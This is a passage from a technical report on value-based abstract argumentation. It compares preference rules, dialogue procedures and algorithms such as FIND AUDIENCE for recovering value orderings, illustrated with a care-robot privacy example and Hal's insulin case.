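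Kaci, van der Torre and Villata, in *Preference in Abstract Argumentation*, compare deletion with four alternatives. The table shows each of them applied first to *c* and *s* alone, where *c* attacks *s* and the audience prefers privacy to autonomy, and then to the whole running case.

| What happens when the target is preferred | *c* and *s* alone | Running case, P > H > A |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the attack | {*c*, *s*} | {*c*, *s*} |
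| Reverse it | {*s*} | {*s*, *d*} |
| Keep it, unless the target attacks back | {*c*} | {*c*, *t*} |
| Keep it and add the reverse, unless the target already attacks back | {*c*} or {*s*} | {*c*, *t*} or {*s*, *d*} |
| Ignore preferences at first, then use them to rank the extensions | {*c*} | {*c*, *t*} |

Amgoud and Vesic's own remedy is to reverse the attack. If every attack is mutual, reversal gives the same result as deletion, because deleting the attack in one direction leaves the attack in the other. Kaci and colleagues object that reversing one-way attacks gives preferred arguments too much power. For example, a parent forbids television because the child has lessons the next day, and the child replies that the lessons have been cancelled. Even if the parent's argument is preferred, it does not refute the child's reply, so the parent needs a new argument.

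This example motivates their proposal to keep an attack that the target does not answer, so that preferences settle only mutual attacks. They concede that it may seem unnatural for a less preferred argument to win. In the running case, the rule also removes the disagreement that values were introduced to represent. *c*'s attacks on *s* and *d* succeed under all six orderings, so every audience accepts {*c*, *t*}, including the patient who puts privacy first.

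Ranking the extensions has the same weakness when there is only one. With *c* and *s* alone, Dung's theory gives {*c*}, and no preference can bring *s* back. Amgoud and Vesic therefore use ranking only as a second step after reversal. Under one of their rules, one set beats another if every argument found only in the second is less preferred than some argument found only in the first. When the values are totally ordered, reversal leaves only one extension, and so nothing to rank, unless there are single-value cycles. Ranking also doesn't help the audience that ranks privacy above autonomy and holds health incomparable with both. After reversal its two extensions are {*c*, *t*} and {*s*, *d*}, and neither beats the other, because this audience prefers nothing in {*s*, *d*} to *t* and nothing in {*c*, *t*} to *s*.

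Kaci and colleagues support their rule partly by arguing that learning more preferences never removes an argument that was accepted in every extension. This would be useful to a robot that asks about preferences one at a time. They say deletion has the same property when arguments are accepted as in EXTEND, because deletion only removes attacks. The running case is a counterexample, since EXTEND accepts *t* without preferences but not under P > H > A. Removing an attack can also remove a defence, and here *t* loses the protection that *c* gave it against *s*.

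They also criticise deletion with a cycle of three arguments, in which a attacks b, b attacks c and c attacks a. If b is preferred to a, deletion accepts both a and b, and they see no reason to accept a. Hal's case has this structure for an audience that ranks property above life, with *need* as a, *replace* as b and *owner* as c. The reason to accept *need* is that *replace* defeats its attacker, *owner*. Reversal instead makes *replace* defeat *need*, so Hal must replace insulin that he was not allowed to take. If one keeps the attack from *need* on *replace*, which has no counterattack, the audience accepts nothing.

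Some researchers doubt that any single rule can be right for arguments whose contents are unknown. Kaci and colleagues trace this doubt to Modgil and Prakken's *Resolutions in Structured Argumentation*, which studies preferences between arguments with an internal structure. The running case supports the doubt. *c* attacks *d* by denying its claim, and no preference should let someone accept both. But *c* attacks *s* by offering a consideration that may or may not outweigh privacy, and there deletion gives a sensible answer. A designer who wants to use deletion should therefore check, for each one-way attack between different values, whether a person could accept both arguments without contradicting themselves.

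## Establishing acceptance through a dialogue

So far, this report has started with an audience's ranking of the values and derived the accepted arguments from it. People in a real dispute often start with an argument they already accept. A patient may be sure that the robot should keep silent without having compared privacy with health or autonomy. A dialogue in which one side defends an argument and the other attacks it can show whether the argument is tenable and which value preferences its defender needs.

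### Proof as a game

In the game without values, a proponent puts forward an argument, an opponent attacks it with another, the proponent attacks that argument in turn, and so on. Rules determine which moves are legal, and a player with no legal move loses. Suppose the proponent starts with *t*, the argument for telling the doctor. The opponent plays *d*, and the proponent answers with *c*, which nothing attacks. The opponent can go back and try *s* instead, but *c* attacks *s* as well, so the proponent wins.

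This kind of win proves that some preferred extension contains the argument. The opponent still does not have to accept it, because another preferred extension may not contain it, as with the two views of Nixon.

Because arguments have values, the proponent can make an attack fail by declaring a preference for the attacked argument's value over the attacker's, instead of attacking the attacker. The proponent must then keep to that preference for the rest of the game.

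### Preferences that emerge from debate

Bench-Capon and colleagues built their 2007 procedure around this second reply. Their reason comes from the philosopher John Searle, who thought that preferences are "typically the product of practical reasoning" (reasoning about what to do) and so cannot be one of its starting points.

However, people usually begin a dialogue wanting to accept some arguments and reject others. A politician drafting a manifesto may know that it must contain the party's main aims and must not propose higher taxes, but be open about everything else. The procedure therefore sorts arguments into desired, rejected and optional ones. In a lawsuit, the desired arguments would be well-established precedents and the arguments a party needs in order to win. The rejected arguments would be those that decide the case for the other side, and weaker precedents would be optional.

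The aim is to build a position, a set that contains every desired argument, no rejected ones, and only those optional arguments that help to defend a desired one. The set must also be admissible for at least one audience.

People who start from the conclusions they want must defend them all with a single ranking of values, and some arguments fail under every ranking. This leaves less room for rationalisation than it may seem to, even though people choose the ranking themselves. Suppose the patient wants to hold both *s* (the matter is private) and *d* (the patient has chosen secrecy), and the opponent plays *c*, the agreement at admission, which attacks both. Ranking privacy above autonomy saves *s*, but *c* and *d* both serve autonomy, so no ranking can save *d* and the patient has to give it up as a reason for silence.

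### The two dialogues

The first dialogue removes conflicts among the desired arguments. The opponent names a desired argument that defeats another, and the proponent must declare preferences that make that argument's attacks on desired arguments fail. If the patient wants both *c* and *s*, the opponent names *c*, and the proponent declares privacy above autonomy. Someone who wants both *t* and *s* cannot succeed, because stopping the attack of *t* on *s* requires ranking privacy above health, and stopping the attack of *s* on *t* requires ranking health above privacy.

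In the second dialogue, the opponent may play any argument that defeats one of the proponent's arguments, unless one of the proponent's arguments defeats it in return. The proponent then has four possible replies, which depend on whether an attack is certain to succeed. An attack is certain to succeed if both arguments serve the same value or if the proponent has already ranked the attacking argument's value above the target's.

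| Order | Reply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add an optional argument whose attack on the opponent's argument is certain to succeed | *c* against *d*, in defence of *t* |
| 2 | Declare a preference that makes the opponent's attack fail | P above A against *c*, in defence of *s* |
| 3 | Add an optional argument and declare the preference that makes its attack certain | *c* against *s* with A above P, in defence of *t*, if the proponent has already put P above H |
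| 4 | Add an optional argument that conflicts with the proponent's own, and declare preferences that remove the conflict | *replace* against *owner* with property above life, in defence of *need* (Hal's case) |

The proponent tries the replies in this order, from the least committing to the most. An added argument may need defending later, but a declared preference also restricts every later reply, so Bench-Capon and colleagues count it as the greater commitment.

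The main worked example has eight desired arguments and five values. The proponent adds three optional arguments and wins after six replies. The declared preferences reduce the 120 possible orderings of the values to three.

A cautious reply can still fail, and the proponent then has to go back and try another. Bench-Capon and colleagues advise attacking an argument with one that serves the same value where possible, since no later preference can undo that attack. They also suggest choosing preferences that keep optional arguments available for later.

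The dialogue procedure is provably sound and complete. Soundness means that whenever the proponent wins, the proponent's arguments form a position, and the declared preferences describe an audience that can defend it. Completeness means that if some position contains the desired arguments, the proponent can win.

Bench-Capon and colleagues apply the procedure to two legal scholars who disagreed about Hal, the diabetic who needs Carla's insulin. Coleman thought Hal must compensate Carla if he takes it. Christie thought Hal may take it even if he cannot pay, because nobody should die of poverty. If Hal has no money, defending Coleman's view that he should not take the insulin requires ranking Carla's life above Hal's wealth, while defending Christie's view requires ranking Hal's life above Carla's wealth. Bench-Capon and colleagues conclude that the scholars differ over whose interests to favour.

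The dialogues don't establish that, because anyone who ranks both lives above both people's wealth holds both preferences. The two positions differ over a fact. Coleman's side adds the optional argument that Carla has no money, and Christie's side adds the argument that she has some. If everyone knew that Carla had none, the next reply open to Christie's side would be to rank Hal's life above Carla's, and only then would the scholars disagree over whose interests to favour. Known facts should therefore be among the desired arguments, so that neither side can leave them out.

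### What a win proves

Suppose the patient's only desired argument is *s* and the others are optional. Both *t* and *c* attack *s*, but *s* attacks *t* back and nobody has ranked health against privacy, so the opponent can play only *c*. Nothing attacks *c*, so the proponent declares privacy above autonomy. The opponent then has no legal move, and the proponent wins with {*s*} as the position.

Yet the ordering H > P > A is consistent with that preference and rejects *s*, because under it *t* defeats *s* and the attack of *s* on *t* fails. The win holds for a partial audience that ranks privacy above autonomy and treats health as incomparable with both, rather than as a value it has yet to rank. To reach an ordering that accepts *s*, the patient must also rank privacy above health.

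A suitable ordering exists in that case, but not always. The earlier proposal *x* is indefensible, although *u* and *w* answer both objections to it, one by appeal to red and the other by appeal to blue. If an audience has no preferences, both replies succeed, so {*u*, *w*, *x*} counts as a position even though *x* is not accepted under any total ordering. Bench-Capon and colleagues do not run their dialogue on this framework.

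If all three arguments are desired, the opponent has no legal move and the proponent wins at once. If only *x* is desired, the opponent can play either objection. Any reply forces the proponent to rank red against blue, and under that ranking the proponent cannot answer the other objection. The proponent therefore loses even though {*u*, *w*, *x*} is a position that contains *x*, so the completeness theorem fails as stated. Its proof assumes that the audience that makes a set a position already has any preference the proponent must declare, but here the audience has none.

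These checks on *s* and on {*u*, *w*, *x*} and the following repair are the report's own. The repair would let the opponent play any attacker that the proponent's arguments are not certain to defeat, and let the proponent answer by declaring the preference that makes the defeat certain. In the defence of *s*, the opponent could then also play *t*, and the proponent would have to declare privacy above health. *s* is accepted under both orderings that put privacy first. The defence of *x* would fail even if all three arguments were desired.

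Under the repaired rules, a win would prove that the position is accepted under every total ordering consistent with the declared preferences. Completing the ranking could make more attacks on the position fail, but it could not undo a defence that was already certain. However, people have to declare more preferences, including some they might have wanted to leave open.

### Letting the listener choose the ranking

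In the 2007 procedure, the person defending an argument chooses the preferences. In Bench-Capon's earlier game, in *Agreeing to Differ*, however, only the challenger may declare a preference. Only the challenger's ranking matters there, because the defender is trying to persuade the challenger.

The defender states a claim, and then the challenger and defender take turns attacking each other's last argument. The challenger may go back and try a different attack, and the defender may withdraw a failed defence and start again. When the challenger declares a preference, neither player may use an attack that fails under it or under any preference it implies.

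A claim is objectively accepted if its defender can win however the challenger ranks the values. In the running case, no challenger can answer *c*, because nothing attacks it. But a challenger who ranks privacy first can attack *t* with *s* and dismiss the defender's reply, *c*, because privacy then outranks autonomy. The defender fails to persuade this challenger but may still believe *t*, because what the defender should accept depends on the defender's own ranking.

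To persuade someone, a speaker may have to use an argument that the speaker rejects. In Hal's case, a speaker who ranks life first rejects the argument that Hal must replace the insulin, but needs it to convince a listener who ranks property first. Bench-Capon thinks this can be sincere, because the speaker believes the conclusion on other grounds. The listener might still feel misled on learning that the speaker rejects the argument offered for it. Bench-Capon's *Try To See It My Way* applies the same idea of persuasion through the audience's values to legal disputes.

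Bench-Capon also describes how two people can persuade each other when each has several arguments to protect. In a larger version of Hal's case, one person claims that Hal may take the insulin, and the other insists that Hal must compensate Carla. One objection to compensation, based on the value of life, is that nobody should have to die because they are too poor to pay. To keep the demand for compensation, the second person must rank property above life. Under that ranking, compensation also answers the objection that Hal is endangering Carla, so the second person must accept that Hal may take the insulin. The first person can keep claiming that Hal may take it only by accepting compensation.

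Bench-Capon compares this with a familiar tactic in which a speaker finds out someone's values on an uncontroversial issue and then shows that those values support a more debatable conclusion. The listener can always avoid this conclusion by giving up the first argument. That might be wise in this example, since the agreement depends on ranking property above life.

*Agreeing to Differ* leaves the rules for such exchanges to later work. Black and Atkinson's *Agreeing what to do* presents a dialogue system for a related task, in which software agents that prefer different outcomes must agree on an action that achieves a joint goal. Each agent's preferred outcome may change as it receives information from the others.

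### How long a proof can be

A winning dialogue in the 2007 procedure is always fairly short, though finding the right replies is hard. Each of the proponent's replies adds a new argument or a new preference, so with n arguments and k values there can be at most n + k(k − 1)/2 replies, or seven in the running case.

To prove objective acceptance, however, the defender needs an answer to every ranking of values a challenger could adopt. The same answer may work against many rankings, but some objectively accepted arguments probably still have no short proof that can be checked quickly. If they all had one, every problem in coNP would also be in NP, because deciding objective acceptance is coNP-complete, and most computer scientists doubt that.

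For this reason, Dunne and Bench-Capon expect any sound and complete method for objective acceptance to need exponentially long reasoning in some cases. They had already proved a similar result for a standard dialogue game without values, where showing that no preferred extension contains an argument can take exponentially many moves. They suggest that proofs may be manageable if they need to cover only the audiences involved in a dispute.

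### Questions that reveal a ranking

A questioner may want to learn what someone thinks without trying to change it. *Discovering Inconsistency Through Examination Dialogues* (Dunne, Doutre and Bench-Capon, 2005) models such exchanges, which include oral examinations, the cross-examination of witnesses and political interviews. The questioner asks about one argument at a time, and the responder may accept it, deny it or refuse to comment. The questioner wins by showing that the answers are inconsistent, or by working out the responder's view of an argument they refused to comment on. A questioner who can do neither must concede.

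Refusing to comment on an argument may not hide the responder's view of it. Dunne and colleagues illustrate this with a cycle of three arguments that has the same form as the one in Hal's case. Every ordering accepts *need*, so the questioner knows the responder's view of it without an answer. Every ordering also accepts exactly one of *owner* and *replace*, so an answer about either reveals the responder's view of the other. The same holds for *t* and *s* in the running case, so a patient who answers a question about *t* also reveals their view of *s*, even if they consider the question about *s* too personal to answer.

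A responder can still lie. If someone accepts *replace* and denies *owner* while believing the opposite, the answers fit an ordering that ranks property above life, so the questioner cannot detect the lie. Deciding whether they will lose by refusing to comment is also difficult for responders, since the problem is coNP-complete.

*Asking the Right Question* (Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne, 2008) proposes finding out how someone ranks life and property by asking how they would defend *need*. Asking only whether they accept *need* does not reveal the ranking, but either possible defence does. If they answer that Hal will replace the insulin, they are committed to ranking property above life, since otherwise *need* defeats *replace*. The other possible answer is that life matters more than property.

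They recommend this question for any argument that is objectively accepted but outside the largest uncontested extension, because the other objectively accepted arguments cannot defend it without a value preference. Finding such arguments may take a long time in a large framework, since even checking whether a given set is an uncontested extension is coNP-complete.

The running case has no argument of this kind, since *c* needs no defence. The robot can still ask someone who accepts *t* how they would answer *s*. If they say that health matters more than privacy, the robot can rule out A > P > H. If they say that the patient agreed to disclosure, they must rank autonomy above privacy, so the robot can rule out H > P > A. Each answer leaves three of the four orderings under which *t* is accepted, so the robot learns less than it would from the corresponding question about Hal.

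## Recovering a value ordering from the arguments someone accepts

A dialogue reveals a person's preferences a few at a time. If the person can list every argument in the framework that they accept, that list, S, may settle much of their ranking of the values at once. The task is to find every total ordering of the values that makes the preferred extension exactly S. Such an ordering fits the person's judgments, but the person may not have had it in mind when making them. Bench-Capon and colleagues read Searle as having no objection to a ranking offered as an explanation after the event.

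### What a full list implies

If no cycle of attacks lies within a single value, S is the preferred extension under a total ordering exactly when no member of S defeats another and S defeats every argument outside it. This gives two conditions on the ordering:

- If one accepted argument attacks another, the target's value must rank above the attacker's.
- Every rejected argument must have an attacker in S whose value does not rank below its own.

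Suppose the patient accepts *c* and *s* and rejects *t* and *d*. Since *c* attacks *s* but both are accepted, privacy must rank above autonomy. The only accepted argument that attacks *t* is *s*, so privacy must also rank above health. Because *c* and *d* both serve autonomy, *c* defeats *d* under any ordering. These choices don't determine whether health ranks above autonomy, so two orderings remain, P > H > A and P > A > H.

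If the patient accepts *c* and *t* instead, neither attacks the other. At least one of them must defeat *s*, but it could be either, so the list implies only that health or autonomy, or both, ranks above privacy. Four orderings satisfy this condition, and no preference between two values is common to all four.

The four arguments in the running case can form 14 other sets, but no value ordering fits any of them. A patient who lists one of these sets as the arguments they accept has made a mistake or has different arguments or attacks in mind.

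### The FIND AUDIENCE algorithm

Dunne and Bench-Capon, in *Identifying Audience Preferences in Legal and Social Domains*, published an algorithm for this task in 2004 and called it FIND AUDIENCE. It takes a framework and a set S and builds up a list of preferences:

1. Start with no preferences.
2. For each attack between two members of S, record that the target's value ranks above the attacker's. Report failure if the two values are the same.
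3. Add every preference that follows from those recorded. Report failure if they contradict each other.
4. For each rejected argument whose value some member of S shares, look for an attacker in S whose value is not recorded as lower. Report failure if there is none.
5. For each rejected argument whose value no member of S shares, choose any attacker in S and record that its value ranks above the rejected argument's. Report failure if there is none.
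6. Return the recorded preferences, together with any that follow from them.

For {*c*, *s*}, step 2 records P above A and step 5 records P above H, which is the right answer. For {*c*, *t*}, step 5 may choose either attacker of *s*, so the algorithm returns "H above P" or "A above P", but never the weaker condition that at least one of them holds. Each answer is correct in that every ordering that respects it accepts exactly {*c*, *t*}. But a robot that reported "this patient puts health above privacy" would claim more than the patient's list supports, because A > P > H also fits the list.

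Dunne and Bench-Capon give a running time of O(n²) for n arguments, since the main steps compare pairs of arguments. The standard method for step 3 takes about k³ operations for k values, which could exceed this bound if a framework has many values relative to its number of arguments.

A full list of accepted arguments gives the status of every argument, so only the values remain to be ranked. This is why the quadratic bound is possible, even though it is NP-complete to decide whether a single given argument is accepted under at least one ordering. With a single argument, one must also work out which other arguments the audience accepts. In the translation from 3-SAT, the full list already shows which variables are true, and checking a given assignment is easy.

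For the same reason, the members of S may be defensible even when FIND AUDIENCE fails on S. The argument *need*, that Hal may take the insulin, is accepted under every ordering. FIND AUDIENCE still fails on the set {*need*}, because at least one other argument is also accepted under each ordering.

### Where the algorithm goes wrong

Step 4 checks that the recorded preferences do not already make an attack fail, but it records nothing to ensure the attack succeeds. The check and repair below are this report's own.

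This example has two values, a and b, and four arguments. The accepted set S contains *x1*, with value a, and *x2*, with value b. The rejected arguments are *z1*, with value a, and *z2*, with value b. The only attacks are *x2* on *z1* and *x1* on *z2*. Since S contains no conflict, step 2 records no preferences. Step 4 finds an attacker for each rejected argument, and no recorded preference rules either attacker out. The algorithm therefore returns an empty list of preferences, which should mean that every total ordering accepts exactly {*x1*, *x2*}.

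| Ordering | Attack that fails | Preferred extension |
|---|---|---|
| a > b | *x2* on *z1* | {*x1*, *x2*, *z1*} |
| b > a | *x1* on *z2* | {*x1*, *x2*, *z2*} |

No total ordering allows an audience to reject both *z1* and *z2*, because rejecting *z1* requires ranking b above a, and rejecting *z2* requires ranking a above b. Rejecting both would be right only for an audience that holds the two values incomparable, since both attacks then succeed.

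As the published proof states, it is enough for some member of S to defeat the rejected argument, but step 4 does not guarantee that any member does. The same step appears in the 2004 paper, in Bench-Capon and colleagues' 2005 technical report and in their 2007 article. The 2005 report also has a misprint in the test for contradictory preferences, which the article corrects. The versions differ in what they return. The 2004 algorithm returns any total ordering consistent with the recorded preferences, so on this example it returns a > b or b > a, both of which are wrong.

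The algorithm can also return a wrong ordering even when a correct one exists. If we remove *z2* from the framework, the accepted set under b > a is exactly {*x1*, *x2*}, but the 2004 version may still return a > b.

Only reported successes need checking, because each reported failure rests on a condition that no total ordering could meet. One run of EXTEND is enough to check a total ordering.

### Building the ordering from the top

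The repair first checks that no member of S attacks another with the same value. It then ranks the values one at a time, starting with the highest. It may place a value next if two conditions hold:

- It has already placed every value that must outrank this one because of an attack within S.
- Each rejected argument with this value has an attacker in S whose value is the same or already placed.

If some values remain and none of them can go next, no ordering exists.

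If the procedure places every value, the ordering meets both conditions on S by construction. The procedure also cannot get stuck if a correct ordering exists. In any correct ordering, every value above the highest unplaced one has already been placed. Whatever must rank above that value is therefore in place, and the procedure can place it next.

For {*c*, *s*}, only privacy can come first, because autonomy must come after privacy and *s* must defeat *t*. Health and autonomy can then follow in either order. For {*c*, *t*}, health or autonomy can come first but privacy cannot, and the remaining two values can follow in any order, which gives exactly the four orderings found earlier. In the example with *x1* and *x2*, each value must come after the other, so the procedure correctly finds no ordering.

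The procedure never has to undo a choice, because placing a value in the ordering can only make the remaining values easier to place. Conditions of the form "health above privacy or autonomy above privacy" are therefore easier to satisfy together than the similar-looking clauses of a 3-SAT formula, where making a variable true can falsify a clause that contains its negation. With suitable bookkeeping, the procedure examines each attack a fixed number of times, so its running time is linear in the number of arguments and attacks, like that of EXTEND.

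The same procedure can show which preferences the list S establishes. If it succeeds for S but fails when w is also required to outrank v, then every ordering that fits S ranks v above w. In the running case, {*c*, *s*} establishes that privacy ranks above both other values, but {*c*, *t*} establishes no preference between any two values. A robot should report only preferences that pass this test.

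### Incomplete lists

People often mention only the arguments they consider important. A patient might say that the matter is private and never bring up the agreement at admission. For such cases, Bench-Capon and colleagues propose a modified algorithm that looks for an audience for which S is admissible, meaning that S can defend itself, even if the audience also accepts other arguments. In this version, steps 4 and 5 consider only the rejected arguments that attack a member of S.

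The modified algorithm fails on {*s*}, because *c* attacks *s* and *s* does not attack back. Yet {*s*} is admissible under P > H > A, because the attack from *c* fails under that ranking. The algorithm does not account for attacks on S that fail because of the ranking.

The top-down procedure can allow for it. S no longer needs to attack an outside argument that attacks it if all the members under attack have values that are already placed. The procedure can ignore arguments that do not attack S. For {*s*}, it then gives the two orderings that put privacy first. The correctness argument is unchanged.

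Even so, the procedure can return the wrong ordering if the list is incomplete. Suppose someone lists only *need* in Hal's case. The set {*need*} can defend itself only if life ranks above property, so the procedure returns that ordering. But the person may rank property first and accept *need* for a reason they didn't list, which is that Hal will replace the insulin. Allowing for this would require considering every way of completing the list, which is the NP-complete problem again.

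### Deciding whether to speak

Dunne and Bench-Capon thought FIND AUDIENCE could help people decide whether to add an argument to a dispute. If the arguments they favour already form the preferred extension for some value ordering they are willing to adopt, they should not add another.

If no value ordering lets someone hold all the arguments they favour, they should look for a new argument that would form a preferred extension together with those arguments. For example, no ordering lets the patient hold both *s* and *d*. But suppose the patient says that they have since withdrawn the agreement, and this new argument serves autonomy and attacks *c*. Then *s*, *d* and the new argument form the preferred extension under every ordering that does not put health first.

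Dunne and Bench-Capon's last suggestion, adding an argument that the person does not want to accept, can never turn the favoured set into the preferred extension. To be the preferred extension of the enlarged framework, the set would have to be free of internal defeats and defeat every argument outside it, including all the original ones. It would then have been the preferred extension before the argument was added.

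### Preferences between individual arguments

Some researchers have studied the same inverse problem for preferences between arguments instead of values. Mahesar, Oren and Vasconcelos (2024), in *An Extension-based Approach for Computing and Verifying Preferences in Abstract Argumentation*, start from an accepted set and list the preferences that would produce it. They distinguish three cases:

- If an outside argument attacks an accepted one that no other accepted argument defends, the accepted argument must be preferred.
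- If an accepted argument attacks an outside one that does not attack back, the outside argument must not be preferred.
- If an outside argument attacks an accepted one that another accepted argument defends, any preference between the two will do.

The number of combinations can grow exponentially. For one extension of a framework with five arguments, Mahesar and colleagues list 12 sets of preferences. They therefore give a faster method that picks one option at random in each case. They also give a check that applies the preferences and recomputes the extension. In an earlier paper, *Preference Elicitation in Assumption-Based Argumentation*, Mahesar, Oren and Vasconcelos (2020) study which preferences between assumptions would lead to a given set of conclusions.

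Their method works less well for value-based frameworks. It requires that no accepted argument attack another, so it cannot start from {*c*, *s*}, which contains an argument and its attacker. It can start from {*c*, *t*}, for which the three cases give 36 sets of preferences. Only three of these match a total ordering of the values, and some are circular. The ordering H > P > A produces {*c*, *t*} but is missing, because the second case does not allow *s* to be preferred to *c*. Under that ordering, *t* defeats *s* on its own, so *c* does not need to defeat it.

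Dunne and Bench-Capon also point out that preferences between individual arguments can make any given argument acceptable, because one can rank that argument above all the others. With a value ordering, raising one argument also raises every other argument that promotes the same value, and an attack between two of them still succeeds. A value ordering that fits someone's whole list is therefore better evidence of how they reason than a set of preferences tailored to each argument.

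### Choosing questions

A robot could ask about one argument at a time instead of requesting a full list of the arguments someone accepts. Dunne and Bench-Capon raised the problem of choosing questions whose answers would determine an unknown value ordering, but left it open.

A question is useful only if the orderings still possible imply different answers. In the running case, asking about *c* or *d* rules out no orderings, but one answer about *s* or *t* shows whether privacy comes first. No further question about accepting these arguments can distinguish P > H > A from P > A > H, because both have the same extension. The robot does not need to distinguish them for this decision, because that one answer already shows which action the patient's ranking supports.

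If the full ordering matters, the questioner needs other arguments. Suppose one argument is for waking a patient to check their heart, another is for letting them sleep as they asked, and the two attack each other. If nothing else attacks either one, the argument that the person being questioned accepts shows whether they rank health above autonomy.

With a pair like this for every two values, finding the ordering is a sorting problem. Three values need at most three questions. Ten values have 45 pairs, but inserting the values one at a time, halving the range of possible positions with each question, takes at most 25 questions. No method can guarantee fewer than 22, because 21 yes-or-no answers can distinguish only about 2.1 million cases and there are more than 3.6 million orderings. But someone who puts autonomy first when the issue is sleep may not do so when it is medication, so a ranking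 built from invented cases needs checking against the real case.

When arguments have several attackers, finding a useful question is hard. Checking whether a question could have two different answers means deciding whether an argument is accepted under some orderings but not others, which is NP-complete. If there are only a few values, one can compute the extension for every remaining ordering and choose the question that divides those orderings most evenly.

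### Inconsistent answers

Real people's answers may not fit any ordering. Suppose the patient accepts *c*, *s* and *d*, overlooking that *c* rules out *d*. An exact method would find no ordering, though most people would say the patient seems to put privacy first.

Kido and Liao (2019), in *A Bayesian Approach to Direct and Inverse Abstract Argumentation Problems*, handle errors of this kind with probabilities, although they infer attacks rather than value orderings. They give each possible attack a prior probability and revise it based on which sets of arguments people find acceptable. In the strictest version of their model, a set has probability 1 of being found acceptable if it is an extension and 0 otherwise. A more tolerant version uses the proportion of arguments on which the set and the closest extension agree.

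One can apply the tolerant version to orderings by keeping the attacks fixed and giving the six orderings equal prior probability. The calculations below are the report's own. The patient's answers agree with the extension {*c*, *s*} on three arguments out of four and with {*c*, *t*} on one. The probability that privacy comes first therefore rises from 1/3 to

> (2 × 3/4) / (2 × 3/4 + 4 × 1/4) = 0.6

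But if the patient had correctly rejected *d*, the scores would have been 4/4 and 2/4, and the probability only 0.5. The contradictory answers would therefore give more confidence than the consistent ones. This makes no sense, because every ordering rejects *d*, so a mistake about it gives no information about the patient's ranking.

It is better to assume that each answer may be wrong. If each has a 10 per cent chance of error and the errors are independent, only the answers about *s* and *t* affect the comparison, so the probability that privacy comes first is about 98 per cent whether or not the patient accepts *d*. If the patient treats *s* and *t* as a single question, so that the second answer adds no information, the probability falls to about 82 per cent. Repeating a question adds less information than the formula suggests, because a patient who has misunderstood an argument will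 probably misunderstand it again.

Another source of error is that the same judgments can fit several sets of attacks. Kido and Liao give an example in which three different sets all explain why someone accepts two arguments out of three. In the running case, the patient may accept both *c* and *s* because privacy outweighs the agreement, or because they see no conflict between agreeing to disclosure and wanting privacy. If the patient sees no attack from *c* on *s*, their answers also fit A > P > H. The robot should therefore ask whether the agreement counts against keeping the matter private before it concludes that privacy ranks above autonomy. Explaining several people's judgments about attacks at once is a further problem and is part of combining their views.

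Kido and Liao argue that their model predicts people's judgments reasonably well. According to a note on the preprint, the journal *Artificial Intelligence* rejected it. Even good predictions about which arguments people accept would not show that a method had found their values.

### Choices and written reasons

A person's choice can reveal as much about their value ordering as a list of the arguments they accept. A patient who wants the robot to keep silent must rank privacy first, provided that their reasons are among the four arguments. The inference fails if they have some other reason, such as distrust of this particular doctor.

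Written reasons can help check this, but counting how often someone mentions each value is not enough. A patient who writes "I did agree when I came in, but this is nobody else's business" mentions autonomy once and privacy once. We can infer the ranking from the word "but", which shows that the patient accepts *c* and still holds *s* against it. A program that estimates rankings from text therefore has to identify the arguments, the values they serve, and whether the writer accepts them.

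Any such estimate can be tested by using it to predict the person's view of arguments that weren't used to produce it. Even if every prediction is correct, part of the ranking may still be unknown. In the running case, a program that estimated P > H > A for a patient who held P > A > H would predict every answer correctly, and its error would show only in a dispute between health and autonomy.

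## What the acceptance classes show about a moral disagreement

Suppose a patient ranks P > H > A and a doctor ranks H > P > A. They recognise the same attacks, and both accept *c*, the agreement at admission, and reject *d*, the claim that the patient has chosen secrecy. But the patient accepts *s* and wants silence, while the doctor accepts *t* and wants the robot to speak. They would agree if either swapped health and privacy in their ranking, and neither has made a mistake in reasoning that the other could point out.

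The framework traces their disagreement to a difference in ranking, and nothing in it favours one ranking over the other.

### Perelman and Searle on rational disagreement

The idea that such a disagreement can be rational has two philosophical sources. Perelman wrote that when people oppose each other over a decision, "it is not because they commit some error of logic or calculation". They argue about which rule applies, which ends to consider, what values mean and how to describe the facts. Searle imagined perfectly rational agents who share standards of rationality and have perfect information. He thought "rational disagreement will still occur", because their values and interests may conflict and each set of values may be rationally acceptable.

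Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2009), in *Abstract Argumentation and Values*, take both philosophers to allow that people can agree on the facts, the logic, the attacks and the rules of debate but still disagree about the decision. In their example, two colleagues are travelling to a conference in Paris, and one wants to fly because it is quicker while the other wants to take the train because it is more pleasant. Neither can deny the other's argument. Bench-Capon and Atkinson use Searle's notion of direction of fit to explain that they disagree because people act to make the world fit what they want, and can want different things.

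The framework covers less than Perelman described, because his list includes the meaning of values and the description of facts, and a value-based framework treats both as settled before anyone ranks the values. It also relies on Searle's premise that conflicting values can each be rationally acceptable, which it cannot prove. Bench-Capon and colleagues acknowledge that the framework uses rankings to explain why people disagree but does not explain the rankings themselves.

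Perelman also used the idea of a universal audience to give some arguments a more objective status. Someone who addresses the universal audience believes that everyone who understands the reasons must accept the conclusion. Its agreement is "a matter, not of fact, but of right", so no opinion poll could establish it. In an early version of his 2003 paper, Bench-Capon set out to show that arguments can be universally acceptable even if their strength depends on values. His result, objective acceptance, is narrower than Perelman's idea because it covers every ranking of the listed values but not people who hold other values or see other attacks.

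### Finding the preference that matters

Dunne and Bench-Capon wanted to know which differences in ranking affect whether an argument is accepted. Legal systems, for instance, rank values differently, but many of those differences may not affect a given case. Dunne and Bench-Capon define a critical pair as a preference for one value, v, over another, w, such that the argument is accepted under some ordering with v above w and under no ordering with w above v.

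The argument *s* has two critical pairs, P over A and P over H. Only the audiences P > H > A and P > A > H accept *s*, and both hold these two preferences. The order of health and autonomy is not critical, since these two audiences rank them differently and both accept *s*.

If at least one ordering accepts an argument, its critical pairs are the preferences that all its accepting orderings share. The argument *t* has no critical pairs because, for any two values, some of its four accepting orderings rank them one way and some the other. An audience that ranks privacy above health can still accept *t* if it puts autonomy first, and one that ranks privacy above autonomy can accept it if it puts health first. Accepting *t* requires ranking health or autonomy above privacy, but neither preference is required on its own. So an argument's acceptance can depend on the ranking of values even when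 the argument has no critical pairs.

Dunne and Bench-Capon also define a critical set of preferences. The argument is accepted under at least one ordering that satisfies all of them, and rejected under every ordering that breaks any of them. This does not help with *t*, because each preference in the set must already be a critical pair by itself, so the definition cannot express "health or autonomy above privacy".

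One can diagnose *t* by finding two orderings that differ only in the order of two neighbouring values but give different results. Such a pair exists for every argument that some orderings accept and others reject, because repeatedly swapping neighbours can turn an accepting ordering into a rejecting one, and the result must change at some swap. For *t*, the result changes between H > P > A and P > H > A, and between A > P > H and P > A > H. It therefore depends on how privacy ranks against health and against autonomy.

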